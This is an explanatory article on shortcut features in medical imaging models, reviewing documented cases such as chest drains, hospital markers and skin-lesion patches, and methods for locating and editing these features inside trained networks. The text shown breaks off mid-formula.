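# Removing shortcut features from medical imaging models by editing their internals

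## What is a shortcut in a medical imaging model, and what does it mean to edit it out?

A medical imaging model takes an image of a patient, such as a chest radiograph or a photograph of a mole, and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Developers train it on thousands of images that doctors have already labelled, and it learns to use whatever in those images predicts the label. Often that is the disease itself, but it can also be something that merely accompanies the disease, such as a ruler laid beside a suspicious mole, a marker that one hospital puts on its films, or a tube in the chest of a patient already under treatment. Such a cue is a shortcut when the model uses it. A model with a shortcut can do very well in testing and then fail on patients who have only the cue or only the disease.

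The usual remedy is to change the training images and retrain the model. A more direct approach is to find where the trained model represents the cue and edit it there. It is hard to tell whether this works, because a model can contain information about a cue without using it, and can continue to use a cue after an edit seems to have removed it.

### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes how the classic type of image model turns that grid into a diagnosis. The first layer slides a small grid of weights, typically three by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map with high values wherever the image matches a simple pattern, such as a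 vertical edge. Each later layer does the same to the maps from the layer before, so it detects more complex patterns, and pooling layers in between shrink the maps. The last layers combine what remains into a weighted sum and convert it to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to move the scores closer to the doctors' labels. Many recent models use a different design, the vision transformer, which also passes the image through a stack of layers.

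At each layer, a model represents an image as a list of numbers, called its activation. In a model that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the list at the last layer has 384 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 384 dimensions. A direction in that space describes a change to the entries, such as raising one, lowering another and leaving a third alone. Researchers often look for a cue in a direction instead of a single entry (a "neuron"). *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: several neurons may respond to the same thing, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

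Suppose a toy layer has three entries, and a radiograph gives the activation (2, 1, 4). The same radiograph with a chest drain in it gives (2, 4, 8). The drain shifts the activation by (0, 3, 4), which is the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the drain shifts the activations of other radiographs the same way, this is the drain's direction in that layer. In real models the shift varies from image to image, and estimating it well is a separate problem.

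### A thousand radiographs

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts for models that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors insert a drain to let out the air that has collapsed the lung, so a drain on the image usually means someone has already diagnosed the condition.

Given 1,000 radiographs, half of them showing a collapsed lung, a model could ignore the lungs and output "collapsed" whenever there is a drain.

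| Group | Radiographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 450 | 450 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 50 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 50 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 450 | 450 |

The model is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and the standard clinical measures look just as good. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 90% (450 of 500). Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears, is also 90%. Its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half.

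The problem shows up in the model's worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy in the worst of the four groups in the table. It is 0%. Two groups score zero, and one of them is patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. These are presumably the people a screening model is for, because nobody has treated them yet.

In this dataset, 90% of images with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of images without one. A model that outputs 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the disease occurs. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) bases its account of shortcuts on the observation that when a cue and a disease occur together this often, a well-calibrated model has to learn a different starting probability for each group. Training therefore encourages even a model that can recognise a collapsed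 lung to rely on the drain when the lung is hard to see.

Holding back some of the 1,000 images for testing does not expose the shortcut, because the held-back images contain the same nine-to-one pattern. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places.

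The medical counterpart of moving the stars is external validation, which means testing on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It was long rare. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cite a review in which only 6% of 516 imaging studies had done it. External validation can also miss shortcuts. The drain-only model's accuracy falls to 50% at a hospital where half the patients in each class have a drain, which makes the fault obvious, but it is 90% again at a hospital that uses drains just as the first one did.

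If all 500 radiographs with a collapsed lung show a drain and none of the other 500 do, the drain and the disease are perfectly confounded. In the earlier version, a model that read the lungs correctly would get 100 more images right than the drain-only model, and training could use that difference. Here the two models agree on every training image, so the labels don't favor either one. Two rows of the table are empty. As Fel and colleagues point out, the standard repairs that give extra weight to the exceptions can't help, because there are no exceptions. A developer who wants to measure worst-group accuracy must first find or make images for the missing groups.

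### Encoding and reliance

A model encodes a cue if its activations contain information about the cue. It relies on the cue to the extent that its output changes when only the cue changes. Encoding and reliance are easy to confuse, and the toy layer shows why they should be kept separate.

Suppose the model's last step multiplies the three entries by fixed weights and adds them up. With weights (1, 0.5, 0.5), the radiograph scores 4.5 without the drain and 8 with it. With weights (1, 0.8, −0.6), it scores 0.4 both times. The activations are the same in both models, so the drain is equally easy to detect in both, but only the first model relies on it. In the second, the weights are at right angles to the drain's direction, which means that the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, 0, 0.48 and −0.48, add up to zero. For a weighted sum like this, Fel and colleagues prove that several common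 measures of reliance are zero exactly when this sum of products is zero. When further non-linear layers follow, no single set of weights shows whether the model relies on a cue, so one has to change the cue and watch the output.

Researchers can easily measure encoding by freezing the model and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the model's activations. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* uses this method to find age, race and sex encoded in models trained only to detect disease, across radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology.

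A successful probe may mean very little, though. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tried to predict which of six centres had made a brain scan, scoring the predictions from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A probe on a model pretrained on about 41,000 scans scored 0.948, and a probe on the same network with random, untrained weights scored 0.956. Predicting directly from the scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, scored 0.95. The centre's signature is already in the scans, and a network preserves it unless something removes it.

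Reliance is harder to establish than encoding, and the studies that have tried find that models don't always rely most on the features they encode best. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six foundation models (large image encoders that developers reuse for many tasks) on 230,697 chest radiographs. For each of 24 patient characteristics, the study removed the characteristic's linear trace from the activations, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, and measured the drop in AUROC. Probes could read the patient's sex very accurately (0.942), yet removing it lowered AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read (0.774), but removing it lowered AUROC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic.

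The near-zero result for sex deserves some caution because the removal was linear, and a small neural network could still recover sex from the altered activations at 0.97. Retraining can also let the classifier compensate using related signals, as Sharma (2026) found in retinal and chest models in *Shortcut or Overlap?*. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with non-linear removal, the ranking held, with sex and race still at the bottom, but their contribution was no longer quite zero.

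In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many models to detect fluid around the lungs, some on data in which age and disease were strongly correlated and some on data balanced by age. They then compared models from the two groups that a probe for age could not have distinguished, because the patient's age could be read from them equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

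Encoding still matters, because a model cannot rely on a cue that its activations do not encode. Among the models that Brown and colleagues trained on the skewed data, those that encoded age more weakly were clearly fairer. But a model's reliance on a cue seems to depend mostly on how strongly the cue is associated with the disease in the training data. That association alone explained about half of the variation in Kim and colleagues' measurements, and the choice of foundation model had no detectable further effect. Sharma reaches a similar view. There is therefore little reason to expect a better pretrained encoder to solve the problem.

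### What an edit changes

An internal edit changes a model's activations or weights to target a feature the model represents. To "edit out" a shortcut could mean removing it from the model's internal representation or stopping the model from relying on it. Fel and colleagues distinguish these goals and allow a cue to stay in the activations as long as it doesn't affect the output. For patients, the important goal is ending the reliance. Researchers have tried three kinds of edits.

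One family of edits removes a direction from the model's activations. In the toy layer, the radiograph's activation extends 3.8 units along the drain's direction without a drain and 8.8 units with one. Subtracting that component from each makes both activations (2, −1.28, 0.96), so any later step must treat them alike. The model's scores, previously 4.5 without a drain and 8 with one, both become 1.84. Resetting the component to its drain-free value of 3.8, instead of to zero, would make both scores 4.5, which disturbs the model less because it preserves the original score without a drain. These edits, called projections, run during prediction and require no training.

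Another family of methods switches off a component that responds to the cue. The component could be a single neuron, an attention head in a vision transformer, which passes information between parts of the image, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a few active items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for one thing. If the component also responds to something other than the cue, the edit affects that too. For example, switching off a neuron that responds to both chest drains and ribs removes some of the model's information about each.

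The third family trains the model further, adding a penalty for relying on the cue. The developer minimises the usual error on the diagnosis plus a multiple of the squared reliance, measured along the cue's direction. In the toy example, the penalty would push the weights away from (1, 0.5, 0.5), which respond to the drain, and towards weights at right angles to the drain's direction.

Editing appeals to developers partly for practical reasons. Cleaning the dataset and retraining works, according to Pahde and colleagues, but it requires the full training set, can be costly and may throw away useful images. A hospital that has bought a model, or a team that finds a new fault every few weeks, may not be able to do this. An edit also has a specific target that developers can write down and test, whereas a model retrained on better data could still learn some other cue. And under perfect confounding,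 where the existing data cannot separate the drain from the disease, developers can use an edit to specify that the model should ignore the drain.

"No new data" needs a qualification, because all the methods that Pahde and colleagues review require someone to mark which images contain the cue, and some also require its outline. A modest number of images can be enough. Fel and colleagues estimated one direction, for the background in photographs of birds, from 128 images (64 birds, each shown once against land and once against water) without species labels. Matched pairs like these are harder to get in a hospital, because radiographs aren't repeated just to compare the same patient with and without the drain.

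The main risk of editing out a shortcut is losing medically valid information that shares a direction or a component with it. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, a skin cancer model may represent the colour patterns that mark a dangerous lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. An edit aimed at skin tone could then weaken the model's response to the lesion.

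## Which shortcuts have been documented in clinical imaging models?

Most of the well-known cases date from 2018 to 2023 and involve convolutional networks that academic groups trained themselves, usually on public datasets. Their accuracy figures are too old to treat as typical of current models, but these cases are still the clearest evidence of what kinds of shortcuts a model can learn and how to detect them. Work from 2025 extends the tests to less-studied datasets and to foundation models.

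### Hospital tags and text markers

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest radiographs from American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

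The pooled score of 0.931 overstates how well the model performs within a single hospital system, where it scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). The pooled score is higher because the hospital itself helps predict the label. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the image, gives 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The network responded strongly to the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the field to show left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

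Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model relies on this information by building training sets of 20,000 patients each. Every set had half its patients from each system and 5% pneumonia overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUROC, same two systems | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
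| 9% NIH, 1% Mount Sinai | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% NIH, 0.1% Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% Mount Sinai, 1% NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% Mount Sinai, 0.1% NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Every skewed model scores higher than the balanced one on data from the hospitals it was trained on, and lower on the Indiana data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset has only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval for the balanced model runs from 0.645 to 0.819), but the difference is in the same direction for all four skewed models.

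During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their COVID-positive radiographs from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this type by combining 112,120 COVID-negative radiographs from the NIH with 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites. They also built a second dataset from hospitals in one Spanish region, expecting the sources to differ less, but the results were similar. Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset. When the researchers swapped the test sets, the AUROC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other.

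Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the score, often highlighted the laterality markers. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's output for the negative image rose from log-odds of −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one-in-a-million chance of COVID to an even chance. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. The positive image kept a predicted probability of almost 99% with the negative image's marker, so the model also used other features. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up into the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, also raised its score. These results come from individual images, so they show that the model can rely on a marker, but not how often a marker changes a diagnosis.

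DeGrave and colleagues note that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the external test (0.70 and 0.76) may therefore come from a shortcut.

### Scanners and hospital routine

Hospitals send patients to different machines depending on how ill they are, so the look of a machine's images can predict the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip radiographs, 3% of which showed a fracture. From the image alone, their models identified which scanner model was used perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and could partly predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78.

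To find out what the model's AUROC of 0.78 depended on, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and matched the comparison images to them on more and more variables. The AUROC was 0.77 with random comparison images and 0.76 after matching on age and sex. Also matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the imaging order, lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing and suggests that the model had learned almost nothing about fractures.

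They ran the same test on a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which scored 0.99 both before and after matching. The test was weaker because there were fewer variables to match on, but the result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that confounded hospital data always produce a confounded model. One possible explanation is that scanner information adds little to the predictions of a model that can detect the fracture itself.

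A shortcut of this kind also leads the doctor who reads the model's score to count the same evidence twice. The doctor already knows that the patient is old and has just had a fall, but doesn't know that the score partly reflects those facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The result was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together, a small but statistically significant loss.

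Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

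In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) examined differences in contrast and sharpness, which are harder to see than inverted images and depend on the machine, its settings and its software. They took 46,894 normal chest radiographs, altered the contrast or the sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because all the radiographs were normal, the networks could learn only the alteration, not signs of disease.

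Zhang and colleagues then applied these detectors to COVID datasets. In COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, the detectors separated positive from negative patients with an AUROC of 0.84 using sharpness and 0.81 using contrast. In three datasets curated by medical professionals, they performed near chance (0.45 to 0.56). A COVID model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on its internal test but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three outside datasets. A model trained on one health system's data, with positive and negative patients from the same hospitals and the same months, scored lower on its internal test (0.78) but higher on outside data (0.75 to 0.79).

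### Traces of treatment

Unlike markers specific to one hospital, chest drains accompany pneumothorax almost everywhere. Zech and colleagues note that drains appear frequently in the NIH's pneumothorax images, and warn that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well but still be of little clinical use.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) cite *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* and a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) as evidence that drains affect how models classify pneumothorax. The 2020 study is about "hidden stratification", the kind of failure that worst-group accuracy is meant to expose.

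If a model detects collapsed lungs less accurately in patients without a chest drain, it may be relying on the drain, but the gap in accuracy doesn't measure how much. Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, in which case even a model that ignores drains would do worse on them.

Sourget and colleagues found another cue of this sort in models that detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). They used SHAP, which covers parts of an image and assigns each part a share of the resulting change in the model's score. In one example, a pacemaker raised the score. The model also used the heart itself, so the shortcut supplemented the medical evidence. The researchers note that pacemakers and enlarged hearts can be correlated without one causing the other.

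### Ink, rulers and coloured patches

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with ink or lay a ruler beside it before photographing it. Kelly and colleagues describe an algorithm that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. They also cite a study by Winkler and colleagues in which surgical skin markings raised both a model's melanoma scores and its number of false alarms.

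Coloured patches (elliptical colour charts) cause the opposite and more dangerous error. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the public ISIC archive of skin images. The patches appear in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. Their standard classifier had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set, but only 0.537 when they left out the images with patches.

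Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into 361 images of malignant lesions. Sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, so the classifier missed about four cancers in five. Filling the same spot with artificial skin did not have this effect, so the patches did not lower sensitivity simply by covering something important. In the reverse test, they painted over the patches in benign images. Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so the classifier still recognised most of these lesions as benign without the patch.

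Nauta and colleagues also trained a classifier on images from which they had painted out every patch, so it could not learn to associate patches with the label "benign". Its sensitivity still dropped from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches in. An object that a model has never seen can evidently disturb its output without any learned association. Paste-in tests are the most direct measure of reliance available, but they need a control like this one, and the whole fall from 0.886 to 0.191 should not be attributed to the shortcut.

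### Hiding the part of the image that matters

Unlike pasting and painting, the main experiment of Sourget and colleagues doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. They hid the region a doctor would need for the diagnosis and checked whether the model still worked. They used 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and five conditions. They trained separate networks on full images, on images with only the lungs visible, and on images with the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangular box that also removes their shape.

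With the box in place during training and testing, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 and 0.72, so the image borders contain more information than these three facts.

The networks trained on full images matter more because developers normally train on full images. For every condition, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. Some results on the lung-only images, including those for pneumonia, were near or below chance.

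Some of this performance has a legitimate explanation, because the heart and any fluid around the lungs may remain visible after the lungs are masked out. To check this, Sourget and colleagues showed masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The resident found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without the region of interest, and one of those was an enlarged heart. A network trained on whole radiographs may also fail on images of lungs against a black background simply because its training included no such images. The networks trained on masked images from the start avoid this problem, so they provide stronger evidence. When Sourget and colleagues tested the networks trained without lungs on full NIH radiographs, the networks scored only 0.51 to 0.63, which suggests that what they had learned was mostly specific to PadChest.

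The same experiment on retinal photographs was reassuring at first. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. In a dataset of 1,345 photographs, the networks' AUROC fell to 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden and reached 0.78 with only the disc visible. Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, and the disc-only network's AUROC jumped to 1.00. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, although the ratio between the disc and the cup inside it is. Masking cannot expose a shortcut inside the region of interest, and a heat map that highlights the right organ does not rule one out either.

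### Foundation models and marketed products

Foundation models learn from much larger and more varied collections of data, which might make them less prone to shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+, and two conventional models that predict many findings at once. They used an image generator to add a single finding, such as a lung mass, to a normal chest radiograph, and recorded how the scores for the other findings changed.

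In all four models, the scores for other findings also changed. Ark+ relied least on such shortcuts overall, yet adding a lung mass raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. Here, the cue for one disease is another disease. Cooke and colleagues suspect that the models have learned something like general sickness, so a patient with one abnormality gets a higher score for all of them.

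The size of the effect is uncertain because the generator is imperfect. Radiologists who checked the edited images saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those edited to add fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of those edited to add other findings. A higher score for an enlarged heart was therefore often correct. RoentMod also builds on an older generator, RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector distinguished RoentGen's images from real ones almost perfectly. If the edited images have a similar signature, part of the shift in scores could be a reaction to synthetic contrast. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may include changes human readers can't see. They tested how the models classify findings, so models that write whole reports would need separate testing.

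None of the experiments described here tested a product that a regulator has cleared for sale, so they don't show whether the software a hospital has bought relies on a shortcut, or how common the problem is on the market. The evidence that companies submit to regulators may not show this either. For example, Badgeley and colleagues mention OsteoDetect, a fracture detector whose maker reported to the US Food and Drug Administration that it raised readers' AUROC from 0.84 to 0.89. This is good evidence that the software helps readers on the test images, but testing whether it also responds to the scanner would require matching or altering the images, as in the studies above.

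### Where the cue is, and why it is there

Anyone who wants to edit a shortcut out of a model most needs to know whether the cue occupies one place in the image and whether it has a medical connection to the disease.

| | No medical connection to the disease | Follows from the disease, its treatment or a doctor's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| In one place | Laterality marker, coloured patch | Chest drain, surgical ink, ruler |
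| Across the image | Contrast, sharpness, scanner signature | Look of a portable scan, taken because the patient is too ill to move |

A shortcut confined to one part of an image is easier to study because researchers can add or remove it to measure how much a model relies on it. The resulting pairs of images can also be used to estimate the shortcut direction. Contrast and sharpness have no specific region that researchers can mask. Zhang and colleagues call them intrinsic shortcuts and note that they are entangled with the diagnosis, because disease also changes the contrast of a radiograph. The signatures that scanners and laboratories leave on pathology slides belong in the same category.

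How much accuracy an edit can sacrifice depends on whether the shortcut is medically connected to the patient's condition. A model loses nothing useful when it stops responding to coloured patches. A drain or a portable scan, however, is real evidence about the patient, so a model that ignores it may become less accurate on average, even at other hospitals, while becoming more useful for untreated patients. Age, sex and race pose a related problem because they can be both shortcuts and genuine risk factors.

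Some shortcuts combine a localized marker with cues spread across the image. The metal token in NIH images sits in a corner, but most of the rest of the image also helps identify the hospital, so an edit aimed at the token would leave most of those cues in place.

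## How is a shortcut located inside a trained model?

An internal edit needs a target, usually a direction in the activations of one layer. To estimate that direction, a developer needs example images with and without the shortcut feature. If the developer already suspects a particular feature, such as a ruler or a chest drain, they can label images by whether it is present. If the shortcut is unknown, they have to examine the model's behaviour to find images on which it reaches its answer in an unusual way.

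### Unusual explanations and unusual neurons

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a technique for finding shortcuts. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score for an image back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons by how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. SpRAy computes the resulting heat map for many images, shrinks the maps to one small size and groups them by spectral clustering. This method links images with similar maps into a network and cuts the network where the links are weakest. The network's eigenvalues suggest how many groups to look for. A person then inspects the groups. According to Pahde and colleagues, SpRAy revealed that photographers' watermarks influenced a model that detects horses.

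SpRAy also plots the images as points on a two-dimensional map, where a group that stands apart is easy to see. The original version based this map on the similarities between heat maps, while *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used a previously unused intermediate result of the spectral clustering. Two pixel heat maps look similar only if the cue sits in about the same place in both images, but a ruler can lie anywhere. Comparing relevance at a chosen layer inside the model avoids this problem, because each image gets a list of numbers for how much each neuron contributed to the score, wherever in the image the neuron responded.

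Pahde and colleagues compared clustering by pixel heat maps with clustering by neuron relevance on a network trained to classify skin lesions. They had added a black ring, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, to 20% of the melanoma images. Clustering by heat maps isolated the images with the ring but not the images with rulers, which were widely scattered. Clustering by neuron relevance isolated both groups.

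The same idea works on neurons instead of images. A method called DORA generates an image that excites each neuron as strongly as possible, then measures how the other neurons respond to that image. Neurons that respond to each other's images are placed close together, and a neuron far from the rest may respond to something unusual. In the skin model, DORA found neurons that respond to rulers and to white hair. Grouping the neurons by relevance also found rulers, along with a bluish tint.

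Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which don't depend on outliers, fit several overlapping clusters to the relevance lists of one class and treat the centre of each cluster as one of the model's strategies for recognising that class. Pahde and colleagues ran these methods on several cues, most of which they had inserted themselves. The table shows their results for convolutional networks.

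| Cue | Clustering images by neuron relevance | Clustering neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ring, skin photographs | Found | Found | Found |
| Raised brightness, chest radiographs | Found | Missed | Found |
| Pacemaker, chest radiographs | Found | Found | No clear cluster |
| Timestamp, endoscopy images | Found | Grouped, but not clearly an outlier | Found |
| Static noise, heart tracings | Grouped, but not an outlier | Found | Found |

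Neuron clustering fails to reveal a brightness shortcut because people interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most, and a slightly brighter radiograph doesn't stand out.

Searching for outliers can miss a shortcut that a model uses often. The static noise was in half the recordings in the affected class, so relying on it was not unusual behaviour. If the confounding were perfect, relying on the cue would be the model's normal behaviour, and the search would find no outliers.

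In the most worrying failure, PCX didn't reveal that a vision transformer trained on the timestamped endoscopy images relied heavily on the timestamp. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 42% when Pahde and colleagues put the timestamp on every test image, but the PCX clusters differed only in clinically valid features. Neurons at the last layer of a vision transformer are also harder to interpret, because they can take negative values and a large value doesn't simply mean that more of a feature is present.

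"Found" in the table means that people who knew which cue to look for could see it in a cluster. A team without that knowledge would find this harder, and an unusual cluster is not necessarily a shortcut. One PCX cluster for ordinary moles consisted of images with red skin, and a dermatologist would have to judge whether that is a legitimate sign. Some of this inspection can be automated. Fel and colleagues had a language model rate how spurious each feature from a sparse autoencoder appeared.

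### From a few examples to a labelled set

Clustering usually finds a few images with the cue. To find the rest, Pahde and colleagues estimate a rough direction from those few and score every other image by how far its activation extends in that direction. In the toy layer described earlier, the radiograph would score 3.8 without a drain and 8.8 with one. An annotator checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and estimates the direction again, repeating this until the labels stop changing.

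Directions usually locate a shortcut cue better than single neurons do. Pahde and colleagues measured average precision, which is 1 when every image with the cue ranks above every image without it. At the tenth convolutional layer of one network, a direction scored 0.93 for rulers and 0.87 for pacemakers, while the best single neuron scored 0.68 and 0.52. In the last block of a different network, however, one neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers, ahead of the direction's 0.77.

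The ranking also revealed mistakes in the existing labels. Some of the highest-scoring images labelled "clean" contained a ruler, a pacemaker or a barely visible trace of ink that the annotators had missed. These errors affect the next step, because an image with an unlabelled drain shifts the "no drain" average towards the "drain" average.

The choice of layer matters a lot, and the best layer depends on the purpose. For pacemakers, average precision rose from 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 at the tenth. For timestamps in the same type of network, the fourth layer was the best of those tested for finding affected images (0.85) but the worst for locating the timestamp within an image. At the fourth layer, only 18% of the heat map fell on the timestamp, compared with 53% at the tenth. Pahde and colleagues treat the layer as a setting that developers have to tune, because no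 layer is guaranteed to cleanly separate images with the cue from those without it.

Some repairs need an outline of the cue as well as a label, and a heat map computed from the direction can provide that outline. But the heat map shows what the model responds to, which may differ from what a person would outline. For the black ring, all the models responded only to the inner edge of the dark area, so the automatic outline overlapped poorly with the true one.

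### The best detector can be the wrong direction to edit

With labelled images in hand, there are several ways to compute a direction. Write *a* for the activation of an image and *t* for its label. The original kind of concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a linear classifier. With *t* = 1 for images with the cue and −1 for the others, a support vector machine finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

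average of max(0, 1 − *t*(*w*·*a* + *b*)) + λ‖*w*‖

The first term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second keeps the weights small. The CAV is the weight vector *w*, which is perpendicular to the boundary.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that this optimises the wrong thing. A classifier's weights depend on whatever helps it separate the two sets of images, including "distractor" signals that have nothing to do with the cue. Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, is the covariance between the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the label:

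*h* = Σ (*a* − mean *a*)(*t* − mean *t*) / (*n* × variance of *t*)

The difference of means is simpler still:

*d* = mean *a* with the cue − mean *a* without it

For a yes-or-no label, the last two formulas give the same direction.

The toy layer shows how a good detector can mislead about the way a drain changes the activation. A drain shifts the activation by (0, 3, 4). Suppose that among radiographs with the same drain status, the second entry has variance 1 and the third has variance 16, because the third also responds to the patient's build. If the entries vary independently, the best linear detector divides each entry's shift by its variance, which gives (0, 3, 0.25). The detector relies almost entirely on the second entry, which is sensible for detection because the drain is easiest to distinguish from background variation there.

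Suppose a developer trains the model until its output no longer responds to changes along the detector's direction. Weights of (1, −0.05, 0.6) meet that requirement exactly, since 3 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. But a real drain shifts the activation by (0, 3, 4), which still raises the score by 2.25. The model passes the check but still relies on the drain through the third entry. These weights would have failed the check if the developer had used the difference of means, (0, 3, 4), instead of the detector's direction.

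Fel and colleagues give the general rule that the best linear detector of the cue points along Σ⁻¹*v*, where *v* is the direction in which the cue moves the activations and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This direction matches *v* only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in every direction.

One experiment tested how much the choice of direction matters on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, in a version where every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water. The image encoder was kept fixed, and only the part that turns its activations into a label was trained, with a penalty for relying on the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalised direction was the difference of means, and about 80% when it came from a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images. Fisher's discriminant, the purest detector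 of the three, did worst, at 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a non-linear one.

To see what lies between these methods, Fel and colleagues searched for the direction that maximises

*R*² × *V*^γ

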